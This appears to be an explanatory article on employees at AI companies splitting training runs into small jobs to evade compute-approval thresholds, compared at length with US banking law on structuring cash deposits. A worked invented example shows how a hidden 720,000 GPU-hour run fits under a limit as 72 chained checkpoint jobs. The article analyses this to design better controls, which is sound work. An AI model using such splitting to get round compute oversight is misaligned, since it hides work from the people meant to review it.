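# Splitting compute work into small jobs to stay under internal approval thresholds

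## Approval thresholds for computing jobs

An approval threshold for computing jobs is a company rule that lets employees start small jobs on their own but requires someone else's consent for large ones. An AI company has reason to want such a rule because training a large model uses a lot of scarce hardware and can produce a system that the company ought to test before anyone uses it. However, an employee can avoid asking for consent by splitting the work into smaller jobs, each under the limit. This can be called structuring, the banking law term for splitting a large cash deposit into smaller ones over several days so that none triggers a report to the authorities.

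Splitting work to stay under an approval threshold is not easy to detect, because almost every large training run consists of many jobs for technical reasons unrelated to avoiding approval. A string of small jobs is therefore very little evidence of evasion by itself.

### Clusters, jobs and the units of computing

A cluster is a group of computers, joined by a fast network, that many people share. The parts that matter for AI are specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI developers use large numbers of these chips to do research, train models and run finished models for customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates of how much computing the biggest developers have.

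An employee who wants to use the cluster submits a job, which consists of a program and a request for a specific number of chips for a specific time. The scheduler, the software that controls when and where jobs run, holds the job in a queue until enough chips are free. It then starts the job and stops it if it is still running when the requested time is up.

Job size is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so eight chips for ten hours and 80 chips for one hour both make 80 GPU-hours. The scheduler has the requested number of chips and hours when a job is submitted, so it can multiply them and compare the result with a threshold before the job starts. The requested size often overstates the real one, because a researcher who is unsure whether a program needs eight hours or fifteen may well ask for twenty.

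A GPU-hour measures time on a chip, and how much work gets done in that time depends on the chip. Epoch AI compares fleets by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations relative to Nvidia's H100. On that measure, Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times the work of an H100, so 10,000 TPUv7 hours equal roughly 23,000 H100 hours. A company that owns both chips and sets its approval threshold in chip-hours therefore gives TPUv7 users more than twice the allowance of H100 users, probably without meaning to.

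Researchers measure the size of a whole training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and totals for large runs are written as powers of ten (10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros). Researchers estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the operations each chip can perform per second, and the efficiency, which is the share of that rated speed the program reaches. Efficiency falls well short of 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

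A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, in many small steps. If the program periodically saves the weights and the state of the training procedure to disk, a later job can load them and continue from there. The finished model is essentially the same whether it was trained in one job or a hundred. This makes it possible to split training into small jobs, and long training runs also depend on it.

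### Why a company would want a second person to agree

Money is probably the most common reason companies require approval for large computing jobs. A job that holds a thousand chips keeps everyone else off them, and chips are in short supply. The hourly price of renting H100s on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a 2026 Wall Street Journal report. A manager who approves a large job is in effect approving a large expense, and most companies have rules about who may do that.

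Approval also gives the company a chance to review safety before training begins. Models that take more computing to train tend to be more capable, and a company that has promised to test for dangerous abilities needs to know that a new model is planned, what data will go into it and who will evaluate it. These questions are easier to raise before the run starts than afterwards, when the weights exist and people already want to use them.

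An insider, such as an employee, manager or contractor with legitimate access to the cluster, could train a model that nobody else at the company knows exists. Colleagues would then be unable to test the model, protect its weights or ask what it was for. If a large job requires a second person's approval, at least one other person knows about the run and can object to it, and the company has a record of it.

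A job's size is an imperfect guide to its risk. A short job that starts from a checkpoint of the company's best model builds on all the computing used to train that model, so a modest amount of further training can change a very capable system. A size threshold doesn't catch such jobs, so a company worried about them has to control who may load the checkpoints. The threshold is meant for work that needs a lot of computing, above all training a new model from scratch.

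### How OpenAI and Google hand out computing

Outsiders learn about computing inside AI companies from interviews with executives and from journalists who talked to staff. Nearly all of this information is about how much computing a team or project gets, with very little about how individual jobs are approved.

Researchers at OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start their projects, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers working on things other than large language models often had their requests denied, or received too little computing to find out whether an idea worked. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), an interview for the podcast Latent Space, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the leadership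 gives large blocks of computing to a few main bets, perhaps three to five for each research organisation. It also gives managers flexible pools, which they can spend on ideas they believe in or use to "fudge with the allocations that we prescribe". Chen uses each round of allocation to ask whether the computing is going to the most important work.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a reason for having leadership direct computing in an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. OpenAI explicitly budgets a large share of its computing for the methods it expects to scale best. Pachocki granted that this is not always the most efficient use, because the same chips could speed up many smaller projects a little, but he thought a company that did that would spread itself too thin.

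Google has a formal allocation process too, but its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it to move computing to projects he thinks important, according to people who spoke to the Journal for the report in the Hindustan Times. At Google Brain, one of two laboratories that Google merged in 2023, each researcher received credits and used them to buy chip time at a price that moved with demand, two former employees, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, recalled in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg article in the Los Angeles Times. Some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps a pool of computing for individual researchers, Dai said, but supply runs short while the company is training a large model.

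In each of these accounts, someone senior allocates compute to a project or team, and whoever holds the allocation then seems fairly free to use it as they choose. A job-size threshold would be an additional control. The flexible pools matter most for such a threshold, because a job there can be legitimate even if no executive has heard of it. Pooled credits raise a different problem, because the account may not be in the name of the person doing the work.

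The same reporting suggests an innocent motive for splitting jobs, since many researchers have had a request refused and still think the idea is good. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down requests for GPUs from the Superalignment team, a safety group. The company had publicly promised 20% of its computing to the group's goal. According to the Hindustan Times, Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Goldie, who left Google to found a company, told Bloomberg: "I don't need to ask like 10 layers above me for permission." In these accounts, people who cannot get computing leave, pool what they have, or turn to short-term questions that might feed into the next version of the main model. None of the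 reports describes anyone evading a limit, but this is weak evidence about how often it happens, because people who quietly worked around a rule would be unlikely to tell reporters, unlike those who quit over computing.

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a job size above which its own staff need approval. There also seems to be no public case of an employee splitting a training run to get under such a limit. This is weak evidence that such limits and evasion don't exist, because companies rarely describe their internal controls and would have little reason to announce that they had caught an employee doing this. Some companies may also have no threshold for employees to evade.

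### An invented example

This example uses an invented threshold because no real one was available. Suppose a company owns a cluster of 100,000 chips and requires a second person's approval for any job above 10,000 GPU-hours. An insider wants to secretly train a model using 1,000 chips for 30 days. Suppose also that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that the training program reaches 40% of that speed.

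| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden run | 1,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours | 720,000 GPU-hours |
| One job at the threshold | 1,000 chips × 10 hours | 10,000 GPU-hours |
| Jobs needed | 720,000 ÷ 10,000 | 72 |
| Arithmetic in the run | 720,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 | about 10^24 FLOP |
| Cluster capacity in the month | 100,000 chips × 720 hours | 72 million GPU-hours |
| Share of the cluster | 720,000 ÷ 72 million | 1% |

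As a single job, the run is 72 times the threshold, so the scheduler would hold it for approval. It could instead be split into 72 ten-hour jobs, each starting from the previous job's checkpoint. No job then exceeds the threshold, and the run still finishes in 30 days if there are no gaps between jobs. According to the Hindustan Times piece, a startup in the Y Combinator programme needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract. That run comes to about 175,000 GPU-hours, which is a quarter of the hidden run and more than 17 times the threshold. It would take up 1% of this cluster for about a week.

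Lowering the threshold would do little to stop an insider from splitting up work. Every approved job uses more than 10,000 GPU-hours and the cluster can deliver 72 million in a month, so reviewers can never face more than 7,200 approved jobs a month. The real number would be far lower, since a few very large jobs take up much of the capacity. Halving the threshold would double the maximum to 14,400. The insider would need 144 jobs instead of 72, which a short script could submit just as easily. Reviewers would spend almost all their extra work on honest colleagues' jobs.

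A threshold in GPU-hours also applies equally to a job that uses ten chips for a thousand hours (about six weeks) and one that uses 10,000 chips for one hour, since both use 10,000 GPU-hours. The company could limit the number of chips per job, which would force the insider to run more slowly or to run several jobs side by side, but this would not stop the insider's total GPU-hours from growing.

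Many companies, unlike the one in the example, use more than one cluster. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Staff may then work on several clusters with separate schedulers, and a threshold on one cluster is of little use unless it also applies on the others.

### Why large runs come in pieces

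Time limits are the simplest reason people split work into several jobs. Operators of shared clusters commonly cap how long a job may run, so that others get a turn and technicians can take machines out for repair. Under a 24-hour cap, a 30-day run needs at least 30 jobs, even if its owner has announced it openly.

The company's cap on job length can even defeat the threshold by accident, because it makes honest researchers split long runs. If the invented cluster allowed jobs of at most eight hours, a researcher training on 1,000 chips for 30 days would have to submit 90 jobs of 8,000 GPU-hours each. Every job would fall below the approval threshold, and the researcher might never learn that the rule existed.

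Hardware failure is the next cause, and it happens more often in larger jobs. The chips in a large training job work in step and need results from one another, so one broken chip or cable usually halts them all. If, for illustration, there is one failure every 50,000 GPU-hours, a job on 1,000 chips stops about every 50 hours, or some 14 times in the 30-day run. A job on 20,000 chips stops every two and a half hours. Engineers save checkpoints frequently so that they lose only the work done since the last save when a job fails. Depending on the company's software setup, the restart may appear in the records as a new job or as the old one resuming, so the number of jobs in a run partly reflects how the engineers handle failures.

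Researchers also go back to checkpoints on purpose. If a model stops improving or its training becomes unstable, they may return to a copy from a few days earlier, change a setting and continue, sometimes trying two or three continuations at once. Management can also interrupt work. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because of a large training run, Dai told Bloomberg. Some people abandoned their work, and anyone who resumed it would have used new computing jobs, perhaps starting from an old checkpoint.

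Scarce compute also leads people to split work into small jobs, even when jobs don't have to pause for approval. A short job often starts sooner because it fits into a gap between two larger ones. A researcher who can use a colleague's credits only overnight will cut the work into pieces that fit in a night, and ten hours would be a natural length.

A parameter sweep also produces many jobs. Before a large run, researchers use small models to try out different settings, such as how big a step the training procedure takes each time. Two hundred trials of 500 GPU-hours each use 100,000 GPU-hours, ten times the threshold in the example. They produce two hundred separate small models. The hidden run uses seven times as much compute as the sweep, but the more important difference is that its 72 jobs feed into one another and produce a single model. Someone who only adds up GPU-hours will flag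 both, though the sweep matters much less to a safety reviewer. Someone in charge of costs might care about both.

### When splitting becomes evasion

Two employees could each run 72 ten-hour jobs one after another, one because jobs of that length get through the queue quickly and the other because an eleven-hour job would have required approval. Their job records would look the same because the scheduler does not record why a user chose a particular length.

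Someone with a harmless project, a slow approver and a deadline may deliberately split a run to save a week. This is probably more common than an insider splitting jobs to hide a secret model. The person isn't really hiding a model, and their manager may know all about it, but it is still evasion because the purpose is to avoid review. Once a whole team works this way, a chain of jobs just under the limit is no longer a useful warning sign.

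A company can ban splitting jobs to avoid approval, or it can require approval for any training run whose total compute exceeds the threshold, however many jobs it takes. The first rule describes the misconduct exactly, but enforcing it requires proving intent, and an employee can nearly always cite the queue, the time limit or the last hardware failure as the reason for splitting. Under the second rule, the company can instead check whether someone with authority knew about the whole run and approved it.

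The rule also catches honest researchers who break it while working normally under the eight-hour cap. That seems tolerable if one approval covers the entire run and all its restarts, as a project budget can. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, uses project budgets. It also seems wise to respond to a first unapproved run with a conversation, and to accuse only people who gave a false answer when asked. Deciding which jobs belong to the same run is harder.

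## What structuring means in banking law

US banking law contains both kinds of rule that an AI company might adopt, one based on totals and one based on intent. A bank must report a customer's cash transactions when they add up to a large amount in one day, whatever the customer's reasons, and customers must not split their transactions to prevent that report. Courts and Congress have argued since the 1980s about what a customer has to know and intend before splitting becomes a crime, and a similar question about knowledge and intent comes up when an employee splits a computing job.

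### The report and the ban on avoiding it

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the US Treasury require banks to report large cash transactions, to help people who investigate crime and unpaid tax. A bank must file a currency transaction report when one person pays in, or takes out, more than $10,000 in cash in a business day, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and four other regulators. Exactly $10,000 triggers no report. Neither does a cheque or wire transfer of any size, because the rule covers only physical transfers of cash. The customer doesn't have to wait for anyone's consent, whereas someone who approves computing jobs can refuse them.

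The $10,000 reporting threshold was still in force in September 2026. That month FinCEN renewed an order that requires some money services businesses near the Mexican border, such as cheque cashers, to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). FinCEN also encourages them to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay under $1,000, so what counts as structuring depends on the threshold. McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the $10,000 threshold to $30,000. Hill's *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (2026) reported that the Treasury secretary had told a House panel that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements.

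For the first sixteen years the Act contained no express ban on splitting. Courts in several parts of the country held that it was not a crime, which made it hard to prosecute people who laundered drug money this way, according to *Structuring*, an archived page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. Congress responded in October 1986 with 31 U.S.C. 5324, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It prohibits causing a bank to leave out a report, causing it to file one with a material omission or false statement, or structuring a transaction, if done "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. Attempting any of these, or helping someone else structure, is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was breaking another federal law at the same time or the structuring was part of a pattern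 of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

The Treasury repeated the three bans almost word for word in its regulation 31 CFR 1010.314, *Structured transactions*. The text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

### The definition, row by row

Congress didn't define "structure" in 1986, and banks asked the Treasury what it meant. The Treasury added a definition in February 1989, according to the Office of Regulatory Activities' *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989), a bulletin for savings institutions. The definition is now 31 CFR 1010.100(xx) in the eCFR. Its elements are as follows, each with an equivalent for computing jobs:

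| Element | Cash | Computing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A person alone, with others or on behalf of others | An employee alone, with colleagues or on their behalf |
| Act | Makes or tries to make one or more cash transactions | Submits or tries to submit one or more jobs |
| Amount | Any | Any number of GPU-hours |
| Place | One or more financial institutions | One or more clusters |
| Time | One or more days | One or more days |
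| Method | Any, including breaking up a sum above $10,000 | Any, including cutting a run above the threshold into smaller jobs |
| Purpose | To evade the reporting requirements | To avoid the approval requirement |

Every row except the last is broad enough to cover ordinary banking. Someone who withdraws $60 from a bank teller satisfies every other row, having made one cash transaction, in some amount, at one bank, on one day. The withdrawal would be a crime only if the customer had the purpose described in the last row.

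The Treasury made the rest of the definition broad so that people couldn't escape the ban by spreading cash over several banks or days. The transactions don't have to exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days. The bank doesn't add these deposits together for its report, which covers a single business day, but the customer is still structuring if the aim is to avoid the report. The Internal Revenue Service states in its manual, under the heading *Overview*, that transactions on different days or at different banks count as structuring only if their purpose is evasion, and that the definition doesn't add to what banks must report.

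Structuring therefore requires a threshold, a split that keeps the parts under it, and the purpose of preventing a report. A Senate committee report on the 1986 law, which Justice Harry Blackmun quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), illustrates all three. Someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cheques, at two banks or on two days, breaks the law only if the intention is to prevent a report. Someone who splits $2,000 into four payments of $500 does not break the law, because $2,000 would not have triggered a report.

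Anyone who acts with this purpose must already know that the report exists. The justices divided five to four on whether the law also requires the person to know that splitting is illegal.

### Ratzlaf v. United States

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and told the staff he didn't want a written report. They said they had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank sells and guarantees. The casino provided a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks.

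Ratzlaf bought $9,500 cheques, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife asked for two cheques, one each, and cancelled the request when they learned that the bank would have to file a report. They paid off $76,000 of the debt with eight cheques. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf, and he received a fine and a prison sentence. The trial judge had told the jurors that the government must prove that he knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the reports. He based his appeal on the word "willfully", which Congress had put in a separate section setting the penalties for breaking any of the reporting laws.

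Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, agreed with Ratzlaf. The ban already required a purpose of evading the report, so the word "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that purpose. In cases about related reporting duties, appeals courts had also read the word as requiring a purpose to disobey the law. She concluded that the government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew his structuring was unlawful.

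The government had argued that ordinary people don't structure innocently, so anyone who does it shows a bad purpose. Ginsburg replied that a small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of more than $10,000 once, because she thinks the reports make a tax audit more likely. Other people might fear that the reports will attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. She also cited an 1873 decision about a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more. The Court had said in that case that a man who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques was within his rights.

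Blackmun, for the four dissenters, started from the general rule that ignorance of the law is no defence. He argued that "willfully" in criminal law usually means that people know what they are doing, and that someone who arranges his cash to avoid a report can hardly claim not to know that the law regulates large cash payments. He also rejected the comparison with tax. He reasoned that legislators expect people to arrange their affairs around the many thresholds in tax law, but that evading the cash report deprives the government of all the information the report was meant to provide.

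An approval threshold for compute is far more like the cash report than the stamp duty, because when an employee gets around it, the company doesn't review the work.

Blackmun also warned that the ruling would make most structuring cases difficult or impossible to prosecute. Ginsburg answered that juries could infer from people's conduct that they knew the law. The U.S. Department of Justice later reported that prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the ban. It also reported that people already convicted flooded the courts with petitions. The department had lost the case and gave no figures, so the extent of the damage is hard to judge.

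Congress undid the ruling within nine months. Since 23 September 1994, section 5324 has had its own penalty clause that omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, a page on what to tell juries.

### Honest money and harmless projects

The government never claimed that Ratzlaf's cash came from crime. Congress wrote the 1986 law with drug money in mind, but the offence doesn't depend on where the money came from. Since the 1994 change, Ginsburg's business owner would seem to be breaking the law even if she earned her money honestly and paid all her tax. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that she could be prosecuted under the government's reading of the law. Blackmun doubted this. In his view, people who make frequent deposits for legitimate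 business reasons, or whose transactions are "genuinely" separate, are not structuring.

Separating purpose from motive resolves much of this disagreement. The owner's motive is to escape an audit, but her purpose in splitting the deposits is to prevent the report, and Congress made that purpose criminal. Suppose one man makes small deposits because he doesn't like carrying a lot of cash through the street, and another because he thinks burglars might learn of his savings from a bank's report. Both fear theft, but only the second is structuring, because his plan works by preventing the report.

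The same distinction applies to a researcher who splits a harmless run to avoid approval, even if the motive is only to save a week. A definition borrowed from banking law covers this researcher as well as someone hiding a model, because both split the run for the purpose of avoiding approval.

### Five cases in computing

Under this definition, an employee structures computing work by submitting jobs below the approval threshold to avoid an approval that the work as a whole would need. The following cases use the invented threshold of 10,000 GPU-hours, and all except the sweep involve the same run of 720,000 GPU-hours.

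| Case | Total GPU-hours | Does the total need approval? | Is it structuring? | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs chained because of a time limit | 720,000 | Yes | No | Size |
| Sweep of 200 small experiments | 100,000 | Only if the company counts the sweep as one piece of work | No | Size |
| Job split to get through the queue sooner | 720,000 | Yes | No | Size |
| Job split to avoid the approver | 720,000 | Yes | Yes | Size and purpose |
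| Job split after approval was refused | 720,000 | Yes, and the answer was no | Yes | Size and purpose, or the refusal alone |

The time limit is the easiest case, because the researcher would have cut the run into the same pieces if the company had no approval rule. The total is still far above the threshold, so the company should review the run, without accusing anyone. A researcher who knows the rule and is pleased that the time limit makes it unnecessary to ask for approval is a little harder to classify, because neither Congress nor the Treasury said in the definition how to treat someone with two purposes. One workable test is whether the person would have split the job the same way without the threshold. This researcher would have, so being pleased doesn't change the result.

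It is hard to say what the whole is for the sweep. $9,000 and another $9,000 in cash make $18,000 however the customer came by them, but two hundred small models don't add up to one large model. For a safety reviewer, the sweep therefore resembles the Senate committee's $2,000 in four parts, with nothing to report even if someone had split it on purpose. For whoever approves expenses, the total counts. Once the company has decided what the threshold is for, it can decide whether to add the jobs together without asking what the researcher intended.

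A researcher who splits a job to get through the queue sooner is avoiding a wait for chips, not the approver, so this isn't structuring. Nor is it structuring when a shopkeeper makes deposits twice a week because the shop has no safe. The researcher's case is the hardest to judge from outside, though, because anyone can claim the queue was the reason. An investigator could check whether the queue was long that week and whether the same person also keeps jobs short when they are nowhere near the threshold, but neither check is conclusive. The company can still require approval based on size, without judging the explanation.

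Splitting a compute job is comparable to structuring only if the whole job needed approval and the employee split it to avoid that approval. Suppose an employee misremembers the threshold as 5,000 GPU-hours and cuts an 8,000-hour job in two to stay under it. No approval was due, so on the Senate committee's reasoning there was nothing to evade, though a manager might still want to talk to the employee. If the whole job was 720,000 GPU-hours, the split counts even if the approver would certainly have said yes, because the company wanted someone to look at the run before it started and nobody did.

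Banking has no exact parallel to splitting a job after a refusal, because a customer doesn't need permission to deposit cash. The nearest example is the Ratzlafs, who cancelled purchases when they heard about the report and went on buying smaller cheques. Blackmun used this to show that Ratzlaf knew exactly what he was doing. A refused request is even better evidence, because it is in writing, it proves that the employee knew the rule, and it describes the whole job before anyone split it.

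The reason for the refusal determines what the employee may still do. If the project was too expensive, cutting its total use to 9,000 GPU-hours respects the decision, since the company lets people use that much without asking. But if the approver thought the model itself was dangerous, even a single small job that continues the project defies the refusal.

### Totals or purposes

The main argument for a rule based only on totals is that the reasons for requiring approval don't depend on why someone split the work. A run of 720,000 GPU-hours occupies the same chips and produces the same model whether its owner split it because of a time limit or to avoid review. Purpose does seem to be a sign of risk, since someone who hides a run is more likely to be planning something harmful than someone who forgot to ask. That is a reason to investigate hidden runs more thoroughly, but it doesn't make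 other large runs safe to leave unreviewed.

Supporters of totals can also say that a company can measure computing but not intentions. Bank regulators are cautious about inferring intentions from amounts. Banks have to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities, when they have reason to suspect structuring, but FinCEN and the other regulators told them in 2025 that transactions close to $10,000 are not enough on their own to require one. *Appendix G* of a manual by the FFIEC, the council of federal bank regulators, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. Bank staff shouldn't assume this is structuring, and may need to look at the account's history and what else they know about the customer.

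Still, the contrast between measuring totals and judging intentions is weaker than it sounds. Intentions sometimes leave evidence, as the cancelled cheques did. To calculate a total, someone has to decide which jobs to add together and over what period, and reasonable people could decide this differently.

That decision also gives reason to doubt that a rule on totals can prevent all evasion. Every total covers a particular period and group of jobs, so some work will fall outside it. Banks add up cash over one business day, and in 1989 the Treasury told them that they need not build separate systems to track totals over several days. The Treasury could allow this because the ban on structuring already covered people who deliberately spread their cash over a week. A company can add up jobs over a month instead of a day, but only a rule about purpose would cover jobs spread over a longer period.

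One argument for judging purpose alone is that most splitting is innocent, because long runs come in pieces for technical reasons. A rule on totals makes everyone with an innocent reason ask permission because a few others might be hiding something. But asking is a small burden if approvers answer quickly, and it isn't an accusation, just as a bank that reports a $15,000 deposit isn't claiming that the customer did anything wrong. If approvers are slow, the burden is real and gives people a motive to split.

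Supporters of a purpose rule can add that it is hard to get around because it covers every method of splitting, including ones the company hasn't thought of. But the rule is only useful if the company can prove the purpose. After Ratzlaf, having to prove one more thing about a defendant's state of mind was enough to defeat many prosecutions. An employer has less power to gather evidence than a prosecutor, but it doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt before it has a serious conversation with someone or withdraws their access to the cluster.

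Fairness is probably the best argument for keeping purpose in the rules, since a company shouldn't dismiss a researcher over an honest mistake. That is an objection to punishing people based on totals, though, which US banking law doesn't do. The day's total determines whether the bank files a report, and the customer's purpose determines whether there has been a crime. The same division would suit computing. Size would determine which runs need approval, and purpose would determine what happens to people who went around it.

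Ratzlaf's defence, that he didn't know splitting was illegal, is easier to deal with inside a company than it was in banking. The Treasury considered requiring banks to tell cash customers about the ban on structuring, but withdrew the proposal in 1989. A company could put its rule against splitting jobs on the form employees use to request chips, next to a question about whether the job is part of a larger piece of work. Employees couldn't then plausibly claim ignorance of the rule, and a false answer would be evidence that they meant to avoid approval.

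## How people behave around thresholds in banking and purchasing

Banks have decades of records of people splitting cash transactions to avoid a report, and government offices have similar records of employees splitting purchases. These records give some idea of who splits and why. They also include a well-documented case in which an authority treated a pattern of small amounts as proof of wrongdoing, with poor results.

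### Which transactions a bank adds together

The duty to report cash above $10,000 would be easy to avoid if it applied to each deposit separately. A Treasury rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, therefore requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately. All its branches in the United States count as one bank, and deposits made at night or on a weekend or holiday count towards the next business day.

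The words "by or on behalf of" cover both the person at the counter and the person whose money it is. A neighbouring section of FinCEN's regulations requires the bank to check and record the name and address of whoever presents a reportable transaction, and to record the identity of anyone that person is acting for. The bank can then match transactions on either name. The following examples show how the rule works for a customer who pays in $6,000 and then a further $5,000:

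| Second transaction | Does the bank add it to the first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, another branch | Yes | Branches count as one bank |
| Monday, after a first deposit on Saturday | Yes | The weekend deposit counts as Monday's |
| Same day, by an employee paying into the customer's business account | Yes, if the first deposit was also for the business | Both are on behalf of the business |
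| Same day, by the customer into a relative's account | Yes | Both are by the customer |
| The next business day | No | The total covers one day |
| Same day, at a different bank | No | Each bank adds up only its own transactions |

Banks have to add transactions together only when they know the transactions are linked. The Treasury took this rule from an instruction on the report form and wrote it into the regulations in 1987, according to a notice to brokers from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. The draft applied to firms that were "aware" of the link, but the Treasury changed the term to "knowledge".

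It is harder to decide when to add together cash transactions by companies with the same owner. FinCEN had ruled in 2001 on a person with three incorporated businesses who habitually used one company's account to pay another's expenses, and banks wanted to know about less obvious cases. Under FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), banks may presume that separately incorporated companies are separate persons, but should add up their cash if the companies don't operate independently, for example because they share staff and premises and pay one another's bills.

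GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, has since asked FinCEN to simplify and clarify the aggregation rules, and FinCEN agreed. So banks still struggle to decide whose transactions belong together, even though they check identity documents and have had the rule since 1987. An AI company would have the same difficulty with an employee who runs jobs for a colleague, because the scheduler records whose account submitted a job but usually not whom the job was for.

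### Reports on amounts below the limit

Deposits of less than $10,000 on separate business days don't trigger a currency transaction report, but the bank may still have to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN and the bank regulators explained in October 2025 that this duty applies once the suspected transactions total at least $5,000, even if they take place on different days. They expect a bank's monitoring to be in proportion to the risks of its customers and services. There is no minimum amount for suspected abuse by the bank's own insiders, according to *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, a 2026 PYMNTS news article.

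Banks and other firms often report structuring. FinCEN (2024) counted about 1.3 million suspicious activity reports that mentioned it in the 2023 fiscal year, although one report can mention several kinds of activity. The following year, these firms filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports on all subjects and 20.5 million currency transaction reports (FinCEN, 2025). If the totals were similar in both years, more than a quarter of suspicious activity reports mentioned structuring.

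Prosecutors take up very few of these cases. A research centre at Syracuse University listed four convictions under the structuring statute for fiscal year 2026 as of July, with over two months of the year left. The centre doesn't explain how it counts convictions, and may leave out people whose main conviction was for something else. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, there would be only one conviction for every few thousand reports.

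These reports are still useful, since investigators mostly use them as leads to other crimes. Among the criminal investigations that the IRS opened because of such a report, 89.3% started with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency transaction report (IRS, 2026), although firms file more than four times as many currency transaction reports. A report that someone wrote because a customer's behaviour looked odd was therefore far more likely to start an investigation than one triggered automatically by a fixed amount. Many of those suspicions must have concerned fraud or other matters unrelated to structuring, so the figures are better evidence for human judgement in general than for reporting every pattern of small deposits.

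### Seizures from people with legal money

US authorities can also seize money that they believe someone has structured. In a civil forfeiture case, the government only has to show that a violation is more likely than not, and it doesn't have to charge the owner with a crime. The IRS's criminal investigators used this power often in the early 2010s, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audited how they had used it.

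TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. The auditors dropped five that didn't qualify and 23 in which they couldn't tell where the money came from, often because the papers were sealed. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases (91%), they found no evidence that the money had an illegal source or was part of any illegal activity besides the structuring. Most of these owners (210) were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

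Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions to get a judge's permission for the seizure. TIGTA was able to read the seizure applications, or similar documents, in 235 of the investigations:

| What the documents contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 209 | 89% |
| Cash transactions on consecutive days | 203 | 86% |
| Several cash transactions on the same day | 151 | 64% |
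| Same-day transactions that the bank had added up and reported | 87 | 37% |
| Some single transactions above $10,000 | 68 | 29% |
| An interview with the owner before the seizure | 6 | 3% |

In the 87 cases where the bank had already filed a report, the aggregation rule had worked. TIGTA noted that the depositors generally didn't know this, so adding deposits together catches people who know the threshold but not how the bank applies it. In the 68 cases with transactions above $10,000, the owners evidently weren't trying to avoid every report.

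TIGTA also read records of 229 interviews with owners, 210 of which took place after the seizure. In 141 interviews (62%), the owner knew that cash above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted to staying under that amount on purpose. Thirty-nine owners said they wanted to keep their finances from the government. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable business explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash they could carry, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered it. Only one owner in the 252 cases involving legal money took the dispute to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

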